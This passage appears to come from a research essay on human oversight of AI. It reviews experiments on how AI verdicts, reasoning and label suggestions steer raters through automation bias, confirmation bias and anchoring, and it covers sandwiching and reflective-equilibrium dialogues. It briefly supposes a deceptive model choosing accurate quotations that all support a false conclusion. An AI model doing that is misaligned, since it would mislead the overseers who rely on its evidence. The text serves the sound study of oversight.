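An assistant's reasoning may be especially misleading because it makes checking seem unnecessary. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, along with two pieces of evidence for each that they could open on the same page. When the verdicts came without a written explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with only 55–57% when there was one. But explanations did not make people significantly more likely to accept the AI's wrong verdicts, perhaps because they could choose to "do more research" instead of saying whether the claim was true. Overall, they accepted wrong verdicts 35.7% of the time. Every participant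 saw the verdict, so the experiment didn't test whether hiding it would have helped.

Seeing an AI's opinion can change the kinds of mistakes people make without changing their accuracy. For example, two people can each be 80% accurate over 100 fact-checks, even if one rejects ten true statements and accepts ten false ones while the other rejects two true statements and accepts 18 false ones. In an experiment with 290 people, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that participants who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before deciding and made a different mix of errors, even when their accuracy was the same. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

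### When practice overtakes the assistant

By the last round of the Google DeepMind experiments, unassisted raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, either because the raters had practiced or because the better ones kept coming back. Search results and quotations no longer helped significantly. Showing the assistant's full output, with its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

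That is about the same accuracy beginners had reached with the full output. These raters could now do better without the assistant, though it hadn't become worse, and seeing its opinion erased most of what they had gained. A developer who tested the full output only on beginners would have concluded that it was harmless on average and might have kept using it for years.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is a 2024 model, and people would presumably outperform a current model on fewer sentences. As AI raters improve, a developer would have to keep measuring how well both people and AI raters do to know which sentences to send to people and what to show them.

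Some people took part in several rounds and may have rated the same sentence more than once. Jain and colleagues reported how assistance affected accuracy, but not whether any repeated ratings were consistent or whether assistance made them more consistent.

### When people expect the AI to be right

The raters at Google DeepMind had read that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, but someone who oversees a strong model usually expects it to be right. That expectation can lead to automation bias or confirmation bias, and either can end in over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. A labeler with this bias might accept a verdict without opening the sources. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, whatever supports a belief one already holds.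 It might lead a labeler to open the sources but notice only the passages that agree with the verdict.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat and then answered again. The researchers had selected the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat.

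Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time. After the chat, accuracy was 69% for those who hadn't read the arguments and 73% for those who had, but the difference between the two groups wasn't significant. Accepting the model's direct answer every time would have been right 75% of the time.

The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 of those 192 questions (37.5%). This implies they were right about 82% of the time when the model's direct answer was right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model's responses during the chat had supported the correct answer, so the participant didn't have to disagree with it. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's responses or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways.

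People who hadn't read the arguments had better Brier scores. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the group's greater trust in a model that was usually right. A good calibration score can therefore come from deferring to the model as well as from good judgment.

The second experiment gave people much more time and let them check the answers online. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers gave the probability that each answer was right, read GPT-4's answer and gave their probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. For the Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two candidate words for "cry".

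This guidance didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Part of the reason was the suggested questions. Experts reviewed the questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when that answer was wrong. A fair search should have had the opposite effect. Suppose someone is 75% sure of the AI's answer, and a search has a 20% chance of exposing a wrong answer but never casts doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the answer is right becomes

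$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.8} \approx 79\%$$

So when the AI is wrong, four in five searches raise confidence slightly, from 75% to 79%, and the rest reduce it to zero. Average confidence falls to about 63%.

Participants' explanations suggest that they gave too much weight to finding no evidence against the AI's answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, quotes one who found none and concluded that the answer must be correct. Another, who had struggled to understand a legal question, had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". These comments are consistent with confirmation bias, but websites may also be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

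Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers and were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied two to three times as much as those of the two groups that had seen GPT-4's answers. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be conclusive, and they weren't randomly assigned. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if seeing GPT-4's answers pulled both good and bad participants toward its 75% accuracy.

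### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment was much more encouraging about scalable oversight, the attempt to let people judge AI work that they couldn't judge reliably unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a method called sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then do the task with the model's help, and the researchers compare the results with expert answers.

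| Task | People alone | Best result from the model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Questions about a long story, with five minutes to answer | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

Only four people did each task. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring far above the others when working without help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which an overseer of a more capable model could not do.

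Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations. People answered the exam questions correctly more often when they had asked the model less, and most often when they had asked it nothing. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. The exam questions had four options. If people know a fraction $k$ of the answers and guess the others, they score $k + 0.25(1-k)$. Setting this equal to 57.2% gives $k \approx 43\%$. Suppose they then take the model's answer on the remaining 57%, and the model is right about those 57.2% of the time, which was its accuracy when asked directly. Their score would be

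$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 76\%$$

The calculated result almost exactly matches what Bowman and colleagues observed, without anyone spotting a mistake by the model. But the calculation is generous, since it assumes that people always know which questions they can answer and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the others. Some of the gain may therefore have come from careful questioning. Long conversations may also be a sign of hard questions rather than a bad strategy.

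Deferring to the model on unfamiliar questions works only while people know things that the model doesn't. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people knew little about the topics beforehand, and the strategy had no advantage over the model. An overseer who uses this strategy with a much stronger model will approve almost everything it produces.

The story questions are better evidence that people can check a model's work. Participants couldn't have known the answers beforehand, and conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy. One participant's most reliable method was to ask the model for a quotation that contained the answer. Others searched the story for distinctive words the model had mentioned. As in the Google DeepMind experiments, the model helped by finding passages that people could then judge themselves.

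### The assistant still chooses the evidence

An assistant that leaves out its verdict can still favor one side through the evidence it shows. In the Google DeepMind study, raters saw quotations from a single run of the AI, which the researchers picked from the runs that had reached the majority verdict. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, at least 38% of the valid runs had reached the opposite verdict, perhaps using different quotations, which raters in the quotations group never saw.

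This selection did surprisingly little harm. When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters who saw quotations were no less accurate than unassisted raters. They could also see the full list of search results, which may have included evidence against the verdict. In some cases, the AI may have found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A deceptive model would be more dangerous because it could select accurate quotations that all supported a false conclusion.

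One improvement would be to show raters quotations from runs on both sides, without the reasoning or verdicts. The one-round debate presented both sides, but it included the reasoning and verdicts too. Researchers could measure how much the selection of quotations influences raters by giving half of them quotations from runs that found the sentence accurate, giving the other half quotations from runs that found it inaccurate, and comparing the two groups' verdicts.

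The form of the evidence matters too. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants trusted passages more because they contained numbers. Earlier hints can also change how a judge reads evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes cases in which an AI judge with web search kept the same facts but interpreted them more harshly to fit a suggestion in its instructions. The study tested only AI judges, but Recchia and colleagues' freelancers seem to have done something similar. If an assistant gives its opinion at all, it should probably wait until the person has judged the evidence.

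People also need a way to say that the evidence doesn't settle the question. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and only 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, the figures were 39% and 7%. Developers could use a labeler's "I don't know" as a signal to send the item to an expert, but they lose that signal if the labeler just adopts the AI's answer.

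A tool for neutral reconciliation also leaves out its opinion, but its choice of which past ratings to show can still influence the result. Suppose a labeler has rated a blunt answer harshly, and has rated similar answers both harshly and leniently in the past. If the tool retrieves only the lenient ratings, the labeler will probably become more lenient, even though every record is accurate. Showing past ratings of both kinds would make this less likely.

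Quotations also help less with questions of value than with questions of fact. A reliable source can settle whether strawberries contain vitamin C, but not how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who has just lost a job.

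## Labelers who see a model's suggestion first

A labeling project can show a model's proposed label beside each item and ask people to accept or change it. Labelers who see the same proposals usually agree with one another more. Developers often treat agreement as a sign of good labels, but it may also result from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Copying can also make one person look more consistent, because a labeler who accepts every proposal from an unchanging model will give an item the same label when it comes back.

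### How a 6–4 split becomes 9–1

Suppose ten labelers compare two chatbot answers without help, and six prefer A while four prefer B. Suppose also that three of those four would have gone along with a model's preference for A if they had seen it first. The split would then have been 9–1.

The labels now look better. Of the 45 possible pairs of labelers, 21 agreed before (47%) and 36 agree now (80%). The model's choice of A used to match 60% of the labels and now matches 90%, although neither the model nor the two answers have changed. A reward model trained on the new labels would also exaggerate the preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4, and a 90% preference to a gap of 2.2.

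The new split also looks like much stronger evidence than it is. If labelers judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the odds that A is better are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{6-4} \approx 2.3 \text{ to } 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{9-1} \approx 26 \text{ to } 1$$

for the two splits. But the three people who switched only repeated the suggestion, which should count as one extra opinion at most. And if the model had suggested B and five of A's six supporters had followed it, the split would have been 9–1 for B. Scored against the majority, the model would have gone from wrong to right by changing its own answer key.

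Measured agreement between models and people can rise even when nobody sees a model's suggestion. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models' labels with individual people's labels and then with the people's majority vote. For the same texts and model outputs, using the majority vote raised agreement by an average of 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose because the vote removed the minority's answers, some of which may have been defensible.

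### Suggested themes in conversations about vaccines

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a model's suggestions change people's labels on a subjective task. Its 410 participants, recruited through Prolific, produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions, and marked which of 20 themes it contained. Some worked without suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, a list marked as AI-generated, or highlighted options in the form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the human group also gave.

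| Labelers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66–79 seconds with them, though the longer times include an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. With suggestions, people also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that checked their understanding.

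The shift changed how common different motives for vaccination seemed to be in the city. Without help, labelers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal motives. With a list of GPT-4's suggestions, they found it in 19, which tied it for second most common.

Showing labelers the suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better at the task. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Taking suggestions from one model and evaluating another might not solve the problem. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's more closely (0.62) than either model's labels matched those of unassisted people, so labels influenced by one model's suggestions would probably inflate the other's score too.

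Some of the new labels may still have been improvements. With 20 themes to keep in mind, people can easily overlook one. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that infers facts about speakers from their words, a model inferred from the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that the speaker was vegetarian, which the human labelers had missed. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers, so we can't tell how many of the added labels corrected similar oversights. Experts could find out by rereading the excerpts whose labels changed, without seeing which labels GPT-4 had suggested.

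### Suggested events in ambiguous videos

A smaller experiment tried to distinguish useful agreement from a loss of disagreement. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) asked 18 volunteers to mark where events began and ended in surveillance-style clips, name the events, and flag them as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labeled five clips from scratch and five that a model had already divided and labeled. The model's suggestions cut the average time per clip from 190 to 146 seconds.

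To compare two people's labels, the researchers divided each clip into short intervals and computed adjusted mutual information (AMI). In its usual form, this is

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(U,V) - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(U) + H(V)\right] - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the two people's ways of dividing the clip, $I$ is how much one tells us about the other, $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is how much we would expect by chance, and $H$ is the amount of information in each division. Identical divisions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

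Labelers who saw suggestions agreed with one another more (0.67, compared with 0.62 without suggestions), but their agreement with the human consensus was almost the same (0.64 and 0.63). Gutiérrez and colleagues warn against concluding that the suggestions removed noise without changing anyone's judgment, because the consensus for each clip included the labels of all six people who labeled it. Including a person's own labels in the consensus can greatly increase their agreement with it. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, each will match the majority of the five about 69% of the time.

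The consensus may also have moved toward the model, because on average half of its contributors had seen the suggestions. It would be better to compare each labeler only with other labelers who worked unassisted.

Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions mainly helped people place the boundaries of events. The spread in where people ended the same event fell from 2.10 to 1.21, while the variety of labels, measured by entropy, hardly changed (1.18 and 1.17). But the stable entropy doesn't show that people still disagreed about the labels, because the measure pools all the intervals and all the labelers of a clip. If two people agree that the first half of a clip is normal and the second half abnormal, the entropy is the same as if one had called the whole clip normal and the other had called it all abnormal.

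AMI has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the names of the labels. Two people who divide a clip at the same point but call opposite halves abnormal get a perfect score. The published interval length is 25 seconds. If that isn't a misprint, moving a boundary by a second or so would rarely change the score, so something other than small boundary adjustments must explain most of the rise in agreement.

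The editing records show that labelers accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and changed the label on half of them, so they weren't simply approving the suggestions. But they never deleted a segment. They may have been correcting the way the model divided the clip without asking whether they would have divided it similarly themselves.

### Wrong suggestions that labelers accept

When a task has right answers, researchers can count how many bad suggestions people accept. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so they could control the errors. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. They counted accepting a wrong figure as undercorrection and rejecting a right one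 as overcorrection.

People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Oversight depends heavily on catching this last kind of error, since a labeler usually has to apply a policy as well as compare two numbers.

Some participants had taken a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who were more skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed about as well as the AI enthusiasts, so an ordinary pool of labelers may be fairly trusting of AI.

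The advantage of skepticism probably depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose skeptical labelers reject 10 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions and 5 points more of the right ones. They would gain about 3.6 points of accuracy if four in seven suggestions were wrong, but lose 3.5 points if only one in ten were. Hiring skeptics to check a very accurate model could therefore make the labels worse.

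Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, without making them better or worse at judging. Offering performance pay had no meaningful effect. The bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%, so many people may have thought it wasn't worth pursuing. They may also have been doing their best already.

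The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped overall. But Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors than people who started from scratch. Such errors matter when a project takes a majority vote. Five labelers who are each wrong 30% of the time independently will produce a wrong majority about 16% of the time, but if all five copy a model that is wrong 30% of the time, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time too, and measuring how often they agree won't reveal the errors.

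### When agreement and accuracy rise together

An influence that people share can also improve their judgments. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) tested whether decision aids make different people's judgments more alike. They had 643 people estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates in one of five ways. The table shows how much closer, on average, people's estimates moved to the true price and to the group's mean estimate for that apartment.

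| How people reviewed their estimates | Closer to the true price | Closer to other people |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | $7,564 | $2,271 |
| One at a time, with a model's estimate | $104,863 | $122,188 |
| In random pairs | $422 | −$7,773 |
| In pairs chosen by software | $33,132 | $26,486 |
| In chosen pairs, with the software's opinion | $28,054 | $26,314 |

The first and third methods had no significant effect. The model's estimates helped most by both measures, and comparison with the true prices shows that the improvement was real. But the improvement depended on good advice. In a pilot on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the aid was right only 58% of the time and didn't significantly increase agreement. People agreed more on some cases, but on others it led them away from correct answers.

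Showing people the chosen pairs resembles neutral reconciliation, because they saw two of their own estimates and no recommended answer. However, the software picked pairs that the person had ranked differently from how most people would rank them, so the conflict was with the majority rather than between the person's own judgments. The choice of pairs was evidently enough to steer people. Also telling them what the majority thought had no further effect, perhaps because they could guess it from the pair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that such methods could silence minority views, and they suggest that future tools look for decisions that are out of line with the same person's other decisions, which is what an overseer's assistant would need to do.

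Later work with experts also found both gains and harm. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Accuracy improved overall, but experts dropped a correct assessment for a wrong one after bad advice at a rate of 7%. The AI's number had almost as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first number, and more when time was short. No expert repeated the task without the AI, so some of these changes may be the ordinary variation seen in label audits when people judge the same item twice.

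### Judging before seeing the suggestion

The simplest remedy is to record the labeler's own answer before showing the suggestion, as *WhoSaidIt* does. The project can then evaluate its model on the first answers and count helpful and harmful revisions separately. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), researchers who labeled posts first changed about 16% of their decisions after seeing an AI's suggestions. Their final labels still differed from the AI's about 52% of the time, so they clearly weren't copying it. But they were applying their own criteria for relevance, so the figures don't show whether they should have changed more decisions.

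People who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may be too reluctant to change their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly disagreed with their first judgment, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

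Berger and colleagues propose never showing people the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Recombining existing decisions this way beat giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It did about 10 points better when the AI was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong, so at those rates it does better overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The procedure is a majority vote in which the AI has one of three votes, and it needed the second person in 22–49% of cases. It doesn't help either person notice a contradiction in their own judgments.

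Some projects instead show labelers the model's suggestions to save time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labeled the emotions in short texts. Hiding the model's labels lowered agreement only slightly but added about 50% to the time, so the researchers let them see the labels for the remaining 160 texts. That may have been sensible, but an agreement score from two labelers couldn't show whether the suggestions were changing their judgment.

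### Keeping a control group and varying the suggestion

A project that can't collect two answers for every item can have a separate group label a random sample without suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues found the jump from four excerpts to 19 this way. The group should be separate because seeing suggestions can change how people work even after the suggestions stop. Gutiérrez and colleagues' volunteers labeled clips both with and without suggestions, so some may have carried the model's way of dividing events over to the clips they labeled from scratch.

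Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance addressed such changes over time. They split the total effect of assistance into its effect on first use and the change as people get used to it. For example, suggestions might raise labelers' accuracy by six points on the first day, but labelers might then stop checking them and lose eight points, ending up two points worse than if they had never had help. A short experiment would measure only the initial gain. Wang and Baiocchi recommend that some people always have assistance, some never have it, and others start or stop at staggered times. Results from those who stop would show whether they have become worse at judging alone.

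Varying the suggestion at random, as Krügel and colleagues did with their trolley advice, measures steering more directly than either remedy. For the same pair of answers, half the labelers would see a suggestion of A and half a suggestion of B. The drawback is that some labelers would see a bad suggestion, which may make their labels less accurate.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem in a real college admissions process. They trained two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applications. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Where the models disagreed, 4.4% of applicants got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be chance.

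Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers were largely unaffected by which score they saw, unlike the paid labelers who followed GPT-4. This may be because the officers were professionals with essays and recommendation letters to read, and the score was one coarse number among many inputs. But there were so few admissions that the higher score could still have increased an applicant's chance by about a quarter. The test also measures only whether the score influenced the officers, so officers who ignored every score, including the useful ones, would have passed.

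## Dialogues that compare a person's principles with their verdicts

A labeler can accept or reject a suggested label without stating the rule they are following. In a reflective dialogue, the assistant asks for the rule, compares it with the labeler's verdicts on particular cases, and lets the labeler change either. If they amend the rule, the assistant goes on to ask what else the new version allows and whether they accept that too, whereas neutral reconciliation stops once the labeler has settled one conflict. Philosophers have described this process since the 1950s, and language models can now conduct it as a conversation.

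### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Nelson Goodman first described the idea for logic. People defend a rule of inference by showing that it yields inferences they accept, and they defend an inference by showing that it follows a rule they accept. If a rule and an inference conflict, they can give up either one. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in 1971 and named the end state reflective equilibrium.

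Rawls started from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Verdicts that a labeler rushes through at the end of a shift wouldn't count. Rawls also set aside judgments that people hold with little confidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a case where this could be a mistake. A person with far-right convictions may also feel an uncertain pull toward equality, and that judgment might have corrected the others if it had been kept.

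Principles are general claims that should explain the considered judgments and extend to new cases. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit the judgments they began with and changes little else. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and may revise any of it. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred the wide version, though Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it.

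Daniels also required the background theories to have some support independent of the verdicts they are used to defend. A labeler might defend an exception for worried parents by saying that parents use medical information sensibly. If the labeler believes this only because approving a parent's request felt right, the belief adds no support for the exception. A survey of dosing mistakes would provide independent evidence.

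### Four ways to repair one contradiction

Take a labeler who accepts the rule "never give medical dosages". At two in the morning, a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a feverish six-year-old, and says that the pharmacy is closed. The chatbot states the dose printed on the packet for that age, and the labeler approves the answer. The approval breaks the rule, and the labeler could restore consistency in at least four ways:

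- keep the ban and reject the answer
- allow dosages printed on the packet of a medicine sold without a prescription
- allow dosages only when the user can't reach a professional in time
- replace the ban with a rule that any dosage must match official guidance for the patient described.

All four are coherent, but they lead to different verdicts on other answers, even if the chatbot gets every dose right.

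| Repair | Child's paracetamol at night | Adult's ibuprofen for a mild headache | Child's prescription antibiotic, not urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Packet exception | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Urgency exception | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Official guidance | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The contradiction alone is no reason to choose one row over another. An assistant could narrow the choice by asking about ibuprofen and antibiotics, since each of the three rules that allow the paracetamol answer gives a different pair of verdicts on them. But the labeler may never have thought about antibiotics and may make up a view on the spot. If the assistant proposes only the packet exception, the labeler may well agree, but might have agreed just as readily to the urgency exception.

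The official-guidance rule would look worse if chatbots often got antibiotic doses wrong, and the ban would look worse if parents tended to guess after a refusal. Even with these facts, the labeler would have to decide how to weigh the harm from chatbots' errors against the harm from parents' guesses.

### A formal model of the process

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too vague to be a method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) answered them in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* with a model a computer can run. The model represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences with known logical relations. A person has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The commitments can contain a hidden contradiction, but not both a sentence and its direct negation. The model scores the commitments and theory together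 on three qualities.

- Account is how well the theory matches the commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person hasn't accepted.
- Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- Faithfulness falls when the person drops or denies a judgment they began with. Adding new judgments costs nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one:

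$$Z = \alpha_A \cdot \text{account} + \alpha_S \cdot \text{systematicity} + \alpha_F \cdot \text{faithfulness}$$

The program alternates between finding the theory that scores best with the current commitments and finding the commitments that score best with that theory. It stops when neither step changes anything. The score never falls, and the process always ends.

In Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a principle $s_1$ implies $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$ and rules out $s_6$. A rival principle $s_2$ implies $s_5$, $s_6$ and $s_7$ and rules out $s_4$. Someone who starts by accepting $s_2$, $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$ contradicts themselves, because $s_2$ rules out $s_4$. The program resolves the contradiction by dropping $s_2$, since $s_1$ explains the other three judgments.

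A second person starts with $s_3$ through $s_7$, which don't conflict, but the program revises these too. It adopts $s_2$ and $s_3$ as principles, which means rejecting $s_4$. It then removes $s_3$ from the theory to simplify the theory, and finally removes it from the commitments. An equally good option at the first step would have led to $s_1$ and the rejection of $s_6$. Both end states have the same score, and the program reaches one or the other at random.

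So a person with no contradiction lost two of five judgments, because Beisbart and colleagues gave systematicity a weight of 0.55, account 0.35 and faithfulness only 0.1. For the paracetamol case, suppose that keeping the ban scores 1 for account, 1 for systematicity and 0.6 for faithfulness, while a ban with separate exceptions scores 1, 0.8 and 1. Keeping the ban then scores higher overall, 0.96 to 0.89. If the weights for systematicity and faithfulness are swapped, the ban with exceptions scores higher, 0.98 to 0.78. Beisbart and colleagues leave open who should set the weights.

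The wording of the principles also matters, because the model counts principles without measuring how complicated each one is. "Never give dosages except those on the packet" therefore counts the same as the plain ban. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping complicated principles out of the pool. That gives some power to whoever compiles the pool, which in a dialogue could be the assistant.

In simulations with 500 random starting points, the process reached a highest-scoring state 95% of the time. The theory and commitments matched perfectly in 75% of those cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled whole communities and found that every member reached an equilibrium, but the community rarely settled on a small number of them. A company that put all its labelers through reflective dialogues might therefore get more coherent labelers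 who still disagreed.

### A dialogue about respectful behavior

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a dialogue that helps a person define a value and then serves as a personal reward model. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a computer character behaved respectfully while gathering apples among orchards owned by different characters. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger. GPT-3.5 ran the conversations.

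1. The software picked a few varied examples, and the person explained their verdict on each.
2. The language model guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider.
3. The person said which features mattered and why, and could go back to revise their earlier feedback. Seven people in the first study and one in the second went through this revision loop.
4. The software picked the example on which the language model was closest to 50–50, and the person explained their verdict on it.
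5. The language model judged new examples, with the whole conversation as its guide.

Participants then labeled 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked how well the language model predicted their labels on scenarios it hadn't seen. In the first study it scored 68% (averaged over respectful and disrespectful cases), compared with 59% for a version without the reflective steps. In the second study the scores were 65% and 53%. The dialogue needed only four to six examples per person. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels scored 59% in the first study but 79% in the second, so the dialogue isn't always worthwhile when enough labels are available.

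The gain from reflection is hard to interpret because people labeled the scenarios after the dialogue. Blair and colleagues' interviews indicate that the model's suggestions led several participants to rethink what respect meant. If the model suggests that a respectful character clears away garbage before picking apples, and the participant agrees and labels accordingly, the model's prediction improves partly because its suggestion changed the participant's view. The version without reflection had to predict the same labels without that exchange.

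Collecting labels both before and after the dialogue would show how much people's labels changed. Randomly varying the suggested features would show how much of that change the suggestions caused. The accuracy figures also can't show whether people's labels became more consistent with their own definitions.

### Interviews about values and stories about wisdom

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried something similar with 500 Americans, selected to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

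GPT-4 then interviewed them. If someone answered with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan protected, when the person had acted on it, or whom they admired for living by it. It used the replies to write a "values card", with a title and a short list of what the person pays attention to when choosing. The person could edit the card until they were satisfied. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including people who had opened with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". The interview covers part of the search for reflective equilibrium because it compares a general claim with choices the person remembers making.

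Next, the researchers combined the cards into a moral graph, a network in which an arrow from one value to another means that most voters thought the second wiser in a given context. For each vote, GPT-4 wrote a story about a fictional person who moved from the first value to the second, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. They agreed, for example, that helping users put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a list of viewpoints. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The researchers picked the winning values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by their links.

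Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. These figures are encouraging for a process that needs public acceptance, but they don't measure whether it steered participants. People may not notice steering, since participants in Teng and colleagues' study rated a persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

The stories are the weakest part of the design. The researchers had GPT-4 make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so every story argued for one side. The graph may have so few cycles because Americans agree about wisdom, or because GPT-4 had a consistent idea of which values were wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to write a story for each direction of change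 and show each version to half the participants. If majorities approved both changes, the votes would reflect the stories more than the values.

| What the language model does | How it could influence the person |
|---|---|
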